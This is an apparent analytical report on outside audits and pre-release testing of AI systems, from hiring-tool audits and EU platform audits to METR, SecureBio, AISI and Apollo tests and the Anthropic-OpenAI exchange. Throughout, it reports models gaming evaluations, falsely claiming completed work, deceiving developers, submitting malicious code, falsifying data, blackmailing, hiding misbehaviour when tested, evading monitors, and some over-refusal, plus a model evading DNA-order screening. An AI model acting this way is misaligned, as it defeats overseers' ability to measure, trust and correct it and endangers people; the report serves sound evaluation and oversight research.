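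This resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, but the 17 cases are only "potential" ones and may not involve 17 different companies. The Comptroller's staff also could not measure violations the way a meter measures pollution, because whether a company has broken the law depends on how its managers use the software. According to a copy of the Comptroller's announcement on the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, which are the cases where enforcement matters most.

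Gujarat's regulator also knew which plants had to submit an audit, so a missing report was a violation. New York City has no list of the employers that must submit one. It could largely make up for this by requiring every large employer, including those that claim an exemption, to file a short annual statement describing the tool and the role managers play. An inspector could then disprove a false statement. The state bills that Fisher Phillips describes would instead close the loophole for human decisions and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

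None of this shows whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer or less fair. No one measured the tools' impact ratios before the law took effect, and the published ratios come from a small, largely self-selected group of employers.

### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The EU avoided New York's coverage problem when it passed the Digital Services Act in 2022. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have an independent audit at least once a year, so a missing report from TikTok or Facebook would be obvious.

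The auditor must judge whether the platform met its obligations under the act, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the conclusion needs a "reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute degree of confidence. Article 37, as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces it, allows the opinions "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with specific recommendations and a timetable. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out or why it won't, so the next year's auditor has something definite to check.

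The platforms choose and pay their auditors. The act forbids fees that depend on the result, restricts the sale of related services for a year before and after the audit, and requires a platform to change auditors after ten years. Gujarat's much shorter limit did not stop false reporting. The first EU audits went largely to big accounting firms. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, among others, and KPMG audited TikTok. These firms have experience in checking whether a company follows its written procedures, but a recommender system, the software that selects the posts a user sees, can go wrong even when the company follows all of them.

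*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how auditors had checked compliance with rules on recommender systems and advertising in four reports from this first round, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. One of the rules, in Article 38, requires platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. An auditor could check this by confirming that the setting exists and reading the company's description of it. A more demanding auditor would create test accounts with different histories, turn profiling off and see whether the feeds still differed in ways that matched those histories. The paper recommends tests like this, with simulated users.

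Platforms must also assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and this duty is harder to test. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) argues for auditing samples of content with both legal and statistical analysis. A random sample of posts shows what a typical user sees, but it might contain almost nothing illegal even when the platform carries thousands of illegal posts, for the same reason that random prompts rarely find a jailbreak.

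Four reports are a small part of the first round. Platforms can remove confidential material from the public versions, so auditors may have done more work than those versions describe. First reports also can't show change over time, though later rounds could if auditors repeat the same tests and publish enough detail for outsiders to compare results from year to year.

### The charge of audit-washing

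Critics use the term "audit-washing", after "greenwashing", for an audit that lends a company credibility without testing what matters. In their view, a weak audit does more harm than none, because regulators and customers relax once they see a report. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* argues that an audit can find that a system treats groups equally without examining who benefits from it, how dependent a public body has become on the vendor, or whether the body needed AI at all.

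New York's record partly supports the charge. An employer can publish a ratio above 0.8 and let applicants believe that its software passed a fairness test, although the law doesn't set one. Gerchick et al. note that even people who carry out these audits have argued that they aren't full evaluations of a hiring tool. The face-analysis researchers had a similar worry about their own work. Several US bills proposed approving the technology only if it did well on tests like theirs, and *Saving Face* warned legislators against this.

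Defenders of audits accept most of these facts but draw a different conclusion. Deborah Raji, who worked on both follow-up studies of face analysis, told a workshop that auditors lack protection from retaliation, that the field has few common standards and that audited companies face little accountability. According to an account of the workshop on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton University blog, she called for audits of whole systems, including the people who use them, with better tools and clear targets, and for outright bans on some uses of AI. The decision whether to allow a product can be made separately from an audit of its accuracy.

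They can also point to cases besides Gujarat in which better audits changed behaviour. *Saving Face* cites studies from Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more of their taxes after tax auditors examined how the companies prepared their accounts as well as the accounts themselves. Critics would also have less evidence without audits, since the public knows about Amazon's 31-point gap only because two researchers measured it.

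The charge of audit-washing applies little to audits like the face-analysis research, in which the researchers chose the companies, the photographs and the publication date, and nobody received a certificate. It fits much better where the audited company decides whether it is covered, who does the audit or what the public gets to read. Legislators who write audit duties for frontier AI developers will have to settle the same questions. Defenders of New York's law have to show that its faults can be repaired in practice. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If another review of 32 companies still finds many more potential violations than the city does, the critics will have the stronger argument.

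## Outside testing of models before release

The makers of face-analysis software fixed their products only after customers had been using them for some time. Testing a model before release could catch a flaw before it harms anyone. But only the developer has the model at that stage, so outsiders can test it only by invitation and largely on the developer's terms.

### The GPT-4 pilots

In an early example, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and reported its findings in March 2023. The team left ARC at the end of that year and became METR.

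OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, and did not let ARC fine-tune any of them. The released version was better at solving problems and could work with longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that weaknesses in areas like these had limited the earlier versions' ability to seek power. ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

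METR later described these tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. It said they were not an audit, although some people had taken them for one. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would influence the release decision.

By October 2024, OpenAI was using outsiders in three ways, according to Freedom to Tinker's summary of a talk by Lama Ahmad, the company's red-teaming lead. A network of red-teamers looked for new risks, specialists such as government institutes assessed particular subjects, and OpenAI supported independent research on evaluation methods. Ahmad added that there was no clear way to tell which outside evaluators to trust on which subjects.

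### How an engagement runs

Two of the groups that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published their own accounts, which together show most of the steps in outside testing. OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations on June 26, 2026.

An outside test starts with a contract. METR (2026) tested Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR had accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

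The scope depends mostly on the tester's speciality. METR tested software and AI research, and focused on what Sol could do rather than how it tended to behave. METR considers ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models. SecureBio tested biology. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio has also published its own rules for such work, which build on the AEF-1 standard.

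The company then supplies the model. OpenAI gave both groups a version it described as final or as representative of the model it would launch. ARC had no such version in 2023. OpenAI also gave both groups a "railfree" (helpful-only) version, which doesn't refuse requests. METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

One of SecureBio's tasks shows how much the choice of version matters. The model had to design genetic sequences that would get past the software DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. The launch candidate refused. The railfree version set a new high score, and in most attempts it identified a method that evaded one commercial screening program. The method was already known, and SecureBio thought it would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it would not have learned that the model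 could do this.

OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for these tests. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately, and only after the limited release, when the first customers already had the model. Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models on the same test refuse over 90%.

Outside testers rarely get much time with a model before release. SecureBio had pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, it reduced the scope of its assessment and still got one day less than the agreed five business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator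 can refuse a rushed test, but the company may then release the model without it.

Even with suitable access, a test can fail to produce a usable result. METR set out to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

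| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on OpenAI's own measurements than a reader might expect from an independent evaluation.

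The company reviews the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Readers might not have found out if OpenAI had used that right.

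Some secrecy is better justified. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a proposal from an industry body of AI developers, sorts the results of biological tests into three tiers: public, restricted to trusted experts, and private. Information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will do no harm. But if the company alone decides which tier applies, it can also withhold results that are embarrassing rather than dangerous.

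The last step is the company's summary in the system card, which can be accurate and still leave out context. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that refusals on SecureBio's test rose from 66.2% for Sol to 82.9% for Astra, but doesn't mention that the best models had already exceeded 90%. Readers can learn that only from SecureBio's report on Sol.

Comparing scores from different reports can also mislead. On a test of rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, SecureBio's report gives Sol 82%. OpenAI's Astra card gives Sol 69% and Astra 83% "across the same six tasks", so SecureBio's earlier average presumably covered a different set. Comparing SecureBio's score for Sol with OpenAI's score for Astra would suggest a gain of one percentage point, but the gain is 14 points when both scores come from the card.

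### Who tested what in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's card for Astra includes results from five named outside organisations and four unnamed private firms. The named organisations are SecureBio, Apollo Research, AISI, Gray Swan (which develops automated red-teaming tools) and Irregular (a security lab that tests models' hacking abilities).

| Subject | OpenAI's own tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biological ability | Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and four of novel biological design, plus two it is retiring | SecureBio: four tests of knowledge, several longer tasks and a manual review |
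| Hacking ability | Six benchmarks; supervised attacks on a real browser and operating system | Irregular: 258 challenges in three sets |
| Safeguards against misuse | Refusal tests, tests of its monitoring software and automated attacks | SecureBio: biological requests; four private firms: jailbreaks |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages | Automated attacks | Gray Swan: 1,810 attacks |
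| Behaviour | Tests of obeying restrictions and of honesty; 54,218 simulated coding tasks | AISI: simulated hacking exercises and safety research; Apollo: six test environments |
| How well monitors can follow the model's reasoning | Tests with and without instructions to evade monitoring | AISI: four tests in which the model did not act as an agent |
| Ability to do AI research | Five tests | None reported |
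| Self-harm, violence, users under 18, health advice and factual errors | Several sets of tests | None reported |

In biology, the outside results mostly confirm OpenAI's. SecureBio wrote the 322 virology questions that OpenAI uses, and appears to have run the same test itself. OpenAI reports a score of 55.8% if refusals count as wrong and 63.1% if they count as right. SecureBio excluded refused questions and got 57.8%. Excluding them from OpenAI's run would give about 60%, so the two results are fairly close. Companies and academics also supplied unpublished laboratory data for OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts about where to set the thresholds for three of the design tests. But OpenAI set the thresholds, ran the tests and decided what the scores meant.

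The most alarming evidence about hacking came from OpenAI. Its staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a general goal, and Astra found unknown flaws and built a working attack in 29 hours. The version it attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so staff asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In Irregular's main set of 226 challenges, Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone who had seen only Irregular's results might have doubted that Astra belonged in OpenAI's "Critical" category, which requires attacks on well-protected systems. The results may differ because OpenAI could give Astra more time and computing power, as it let the model run up to 64 helper agents at once.

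Irregular's account of this work, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes a flaw that Astra found in a widely used open-source database. Irregular withholds the technical details because the flaw may still be present in systems people use. Readers therefore have to trust Irregular's description for now, though the database's developers can check the flaw once Irregular reports it to them.

OpenAI's figure for Astra's resistance to hidden instructions looks better than Gray Swan's, partly because the two measure different things. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of its automated attacks, counted per query. Gray Swan estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, at least one of 15 would succeed only about 3% of the time. So Gray Swan's attacks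 were probably harder to resist, or Astra was much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. Gray Swan's measure is also more useful to a company using Astra, since attackers can try again.

OpenAI's and AISI's results differ most on behaviour. In one test, OpenAI set extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a second target outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. AISI also used hard hacking exercises, but made it look as though someone had left internet access on by accident. Astra then took malicious actions against open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some of them, it invented identities to deceive developers, or made useful contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra took malicious actions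 against outside projects in 2 of 500 runs.

None of these attacks reached a real system, because other AI models simulated the responses to everything Astra did. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But AISI points out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of bounds. AISI's result also supports OpenAI's caution about tests that find no failures.

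AISI's other results were better. Astra never sabotaged AI safety research in a simulated AI company and very rarely refused to help with it. But AISI tested only a small range of bad behaviour and ran out of time for agent-based tests of whether monitors can follow what Astra is doing.

Apollo had three days to test Astra, with visible reasoning and high-volume access for two of them. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. However, about half of Apollo's samples from Astra at its highest reasoning setting included statements that it might be under test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

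### Which developers take part, and how much evaluators can do

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on METR's evaluations of models from March 2023 to September 2026, which give a rough idea of which developers take part. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. The list has no report on GPT-6 Astra or on any xAI model, although xAI has given METR access and free use of its models.

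This list covers only one evaluator, and other developers may use other testers. It also understates Google's and Meta's cooperation, since both gave METR access to internal models for a wider risk assessment in 2026. Still, the list shows that even the best-known evaluator publishes detailed reports on only some of the leading models. METR published nine in 2025 but only two in 2026 as of late September, probably because it had moved on to assessing whole companies and reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports, which take more work each.

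Money is becoming less of a constraint for METR. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Koivula and Tlaie's figures for a pooled fund imply that a leading company of the kind METR assesses has capital spending on general-purpose AI of $20 billion to $100 billion a year. At that rate, it would spend $71 million in 6 to 31 hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of that spending goes on data centres that evaluators don't need. But METR and the companies recruit from the same small group of specialists, and a company can offer them far more money.

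Other evaluators are growing too. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025. But AISI, despite its size, couldn't finish its tests of Astra. More staff can run more tests in a week, but they can't speed up some of the work. An evaluator has to see how a model fails before designing a better test, and expert reviewers need time to read long transcripts. More funding also wouldn't have given SecureBio its fifth day with Astra, since only OpenAI could grant it.

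Evaluators with more access have more to protect. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A company reluctant to hand over a model without guardrails can reasonably cite such incidents, although testing on the company's own servers would reduce the risk.

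### What a test before release misses

Developers start using a model long before they sell it. Before Astra's public launch, OpenAI put it through an alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. A tester who arrives a week or two before the launch can't prevent harm from that earlier use, and the harm can be serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

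In a January 2025 post, METR argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage risk. It has since gathered evidence from inside companies. For the assessment in which Google and Meta took part, METR had access to the most capable internal models at both companies and at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR could reach this conclusion because the companies also told it how they used the models internally, which is information that an ordinary test of a release candidate doesn't include.

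The product also changes after the test. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and on September 29 it added an appendix to the card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works without a break has more opportunities to misuse its access than a model that answers one request at a time. The results outsiders had obtained by the release date don't show how such an agent behaves over several weeks.

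On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on the company's own tests of health advice because it had misconfigured the original runs. The card reports no outside test on health that could have exposed the error sooner.

Companies choose which outsiders to invite, and so largely choose which risks outsiders examine. The Astra card has outside evidence on biology and hacking, but none on how well the model handles a suicidal teenager. OpenAI has its own tests for that and reports improvement on all of them. The card also has no outside test of whether Astra could speed up AI research, although METR had considered that question for Sol. OpenAI's main evidence on that question includes 41 real bugs from its own research, of which Astra solved 78%. OpenAI judged this below its threshold for "High" ability. An outsider would need those bugs, or a similar set from another company, to check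 the result.

Inviting more specialists would fill some of these gaps, but tests would still differ from ordinary use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they extend from a single model to a product and then to groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to learn much about a model beyond the specific settings of the test. Even so, he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

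Less misbehaviour in testing may even be a reason for concern. Sol cheated openly and sometimes hid its misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about incidents it had caught. METR found this reassuring, since a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR added that if future models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to evade detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* suggests this may already complicate METR's reading of Sol, because Apollo found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did.

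Astra's lower rate of serious flags in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks could mean that it behaves better or that it hides bad behaviour better. OpenAI found a similar drop when it excluded cases where either Astra or the comparison model had voiced suspicion of a test, which supports the first explanation. But that check can't account for suspicions a model doesn't write down. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't rule out concealment, because a tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

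## Tests that AI companies run on each other's models

A rival developer has resources that independent evaluators lack, including computing power, a large research staff and tests that it already runs on its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a red-team exchange in the summer of 2025 and published their findings on August 27.

### How the exchange worked

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models that the other already sold. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also ran the tests on their own models for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence about how such exchanges work.

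The testers used the companies' APIs, which software developers pay to use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests, but its models were still trained to refuse some requests. The results therefore apply to the models rather than to products such as ChatGPT, where other filters and instructions might have stopped some harmful answers.

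OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and published extracts from it, but Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic therefore had to leave out any test that needed it.

### What Anthropic found

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, looked mainly at how models behave in difficult simulated situations. An AI agent, running on a version of Claude Opus 4 that doesn't refuse requests, created the situations and played the user. The scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, in most cases without being told which model it was judging.

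GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their standing instructions encouraged cooperation, they often helped with clearly harmful requests. Models in these tests accepted requests such as shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web and planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request from the simulated user was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours, but it often cooperated less fully and needed a more elaborate pretext.

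Several findings were unfavourable to Anthropic. Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as the Claude models. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to its most extreme form, encouraging users who seemed to be having delusions. Opus 4 was also slightly more likely than the other models to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. However, o3 refused harmless requests more often than the others, scoring high for this in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

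Anthropic's methods gave partly different results. A second agent, which chose its own lines of attack, examined each model 50 times. It also found OpenAI's models somewhat easier to misuse, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude models.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI (2025) tested whether the Claude models obey the right instructions, resist jailbreaks, get facts right and avoid deception. Claude did best when a user tried to talk it out of following its standing instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a simpler test of keeping a password secret.

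To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Their main weakness was to questions phrased in the past tense. Both refused to explain how to promote racism but would describe which tactics had worked historically. After reading the answers, however, OpenAI's staff concluded that the grading software had caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord who despised certain groups of tenants asked what to tell them instead of admitting it. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and an outline of anti-discrimination law, but the software marked the answer as a failure.

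The deception tests, which OpenAI designed with Apollo Research, put each model in 13 simulated work situations, 100 times each. In one situation, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool but could then do much better by using it. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates of deception, and the two companies' models hardly differed as groups. OpenAI also published failures of its own models. In one, o3 was given an impossible programming task, reasoned about rigging the tests, and then claimed to have finished. By the 3/n rule, a model that never deceived anyone in 100 runs of a situation could still have a true deception rate of up to about 3% in that situation.

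### Scores that can't be compared

OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy show how hard it is to rank models that behave differently. The models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer and made more errors. Invented figures for two models show the difficulty:

| | Cautious model | Willing model |
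|---|---|---|
| Refused, out of 100 questions | 70 | 4 |
| Right | 15 | 48 |
| Wrong | 15 | 48 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 15% | 48% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 50% | 50% |

The cautious model makes fewer than a third as many errors, but also gives fewer than a third as many right answers, and when either model answers, it is equally likely to be wrong. The cautious model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, while the model that answers more often is better if errors do little harm. OpenAI found a similar pattern on one of its two tests, where o3 and the Claude models had roughly equal ratios of right to wrong answers. A headline about "hallucination rates" could favour either company, depending on the denominator used to calculate them.

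How a test was developed also affects which models do well on it. OpenAI's red-teamers found the conversations about conflicting instructions by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude, so Claude's high score may only mean that it has different weaknesses. Anthropic had likewise built a set of blackmail scenarios around faults it knew Claude had. This bias makes the tester's own models look worse by comparison. Anthropic then had to modify the scenarios for OpenAI's reasoning models. In that version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, and Bowman and colleagues warn against comparing those figures with the other models' results.

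The test setup also made the models harder to compare. Anthropic's main tests used a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations. In a separate test of sabotage while monitored, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their software, which discarded a model's hidden reasoning between turns, so the result is weak evidence that Claude is the greater risk. Both companies said that they were not aiming for exact comparisons.

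### Attempts at a second exchange

Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped such tests would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Both companies hoped Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would do something similar. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have completed a second exchange with each other. Bowman and colleagues had expected exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and testers have to learn to use unfamiliar models.

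OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's models again. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, relaying a September 2026 report by The Information, describes a proposed legally binding agreement. It would have given each company API access to models the other was already selling, and neither could have kept the other's data.

Accounts of what happened to the talks conflict. Mint and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described them as continuing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". That article relied on a podcast's summary, which is weak evidence, but the original headline, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test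 Each Other’s AI*, also suggests that the talks had ended. ITPro reports that none of the four evaluators OpenAI signed up that November was a rival developer.

Developers also cooperate in looser ways. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He described general coordination and did not mention tests on each other's models.

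### Whether a rival looks hard enough

Exchanges are meant to let a skilled competitor find faults that a developer's own tests missed, but the 2025 exercise gives only modest evidence that they do. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models generally matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic did test some things that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing, and its researchers said they had learned about limitations in Claude from OpenAI's results. But the exchange seems to have confirmed more known problems than it revealed new ones. That is still useful to outsiders, who can't see most internal results.

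A company has a reason to search hard for faults in a rival's models, since exposing them might win it customers. In an exchange, though, the rival is testing the company's models at the same time, and either side may go easy in the hope of gentle treatment in return. Readers can't tell from the verdict which motive shaped it. When Anthropic's researchers praised o3, they may have been candid despite the disadvantage to their employer, or polite to a partner that was about to publish its own findings on Claude. The companies also swapped results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which gave each an opportunity to ask for softer wording. There is no evidence that either did, and Anthropic's report that GPT-4.1 explained how to weaponise anthrax does not look like lenient treatment.

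An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could make it harder for companies to trade favours by arranging the tests in a ring. Anthropic might test OpenAI's models, OpenAI might test Google's and Google might test Anthropic's, so that no two companies would test each other. All three would still want the public to think well of advanced AI, and might be lenient about faults they share.

Both companies also used the occasion to promote newer products. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the findings came out and repeatedly described it as better on the problems Anthropic had found. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.1 had improved on misuse and sycophancy. Neither new model was part of the exchange, so readers had only each developer's word for the improvement. VentureBeat presented the exercise as useful to businesses choosing a model, but the scores were particularly unsuited to that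 purpose.

### What rivals are willing to share

Ehsan argues that a tester learns what a competitor's model can do and where it is weak, and could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The worry about secrets is weaker when the tester has only API access to a product on sale, since any customer can learn most of the same things. The worry about distillation is harder to dismiss. iAfrica reports that shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes.

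Contracts can reduce this risk. In August 2026 OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to a coding tool owned by SpaceX, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It later agreed to continue, with stronger protections for the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. But that was a commercial deal, and a safety tester would want more than a customer gets, such as unreleased models, private reasoning or permission to fine-tune. Companies have the most reason to keep these from a competitor.

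Legal liability may also discourage exchanges. Elon Musk, who suggested a similar idea in 2026, said that a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. Ehsan concludes that voluntary exchanges are unstable because joining one creates a written record of a company's known risks, which companies that stay out avoid. The record benefits the public because it gives the developer a strong reason to fix the fault before release. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of staying out.

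Competition law limits what rivals may agree with each other, for example on prices or output. Publishing test results seems less likely to raise legal problems than a joint promise to hold back any model that fails, but the promise would do more for safety. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption, evidently because they thought the law was unclear. According to Claims Journal, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Ehsan also worries, as competition authorities might, that two dominant companies that certify each other could make it harder for smaller ones to enter the market without making anyone much safer.

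### For a reader who trusts neither company

Someone who thinks both companies would distort the truth somewhat when it benefits them can still believe the specific accusations. OpenAI saw Anthropic's findings before publication and could try similar prompts on its own models, so inventing a failure would have been risky. OpenAI accepted that its models had room for improvement. A company's admissions about its own product are also fairly credible, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 4 was among the worst models for encouraging delusions.

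The reassuring findings deserve less trust. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", but both companies benefit if the public believes that. Claude also played the user and graded the answers in Anthropic's main tests, so those tests could have missed faults that Claude doesn't recognise. Bowman and colleagues say they are unsure how much their methods miss. In OpenAI's deception tests, Opus 4 and o3 sometimes wrote that they suspected they were being tested.

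A reader who wants to rank companies would do better with a single outside tester that runs the same tests on all of them. Gray Swan did this in December 2026 for cheating on assigned tasks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan has also tested models for OpenAI, so it isn't free of commercial ties either.

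An exchange like the one in 2025 provides no evidence about unreleased models. The public was already using all six models when the findings appeared, and the terms reported in 2026 again covered only models on sale. However, Anthropic has been publishing some of the tests it used, including the blackmail scenarios. A university or government institute can run those tests on the next model without an invitation from either company, although the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed for each other may interfere with the tests.

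## Bug bounties, bias bounties and public red-teaming contests

Companies that test each other's models have to agree on terms first, and only their own staff take part. A bounty can bring in hundreds of people the company has never met, and the company has to pay only those who find something. Bounties are therefore a cheap way to find flaws, though they provide much weaker evidence that a system is sound. The main programmes for AI safeguards also now forbid participants from publishing what they find.

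### From report to payment

The company first publishes the scope, which lists the products covered and the kinds of flaw it will pay for, and the rules for testers, such as staying out of other people's data. Someone who finds a flaw sends in a report with the steps to reproduce it. During triage, staff reject reports that are wrong or repeat an earlier one, and grade the rest by severity, which largely determines the payment. Engineers then fix the flaw, and the company may allow the finder to publish the details.

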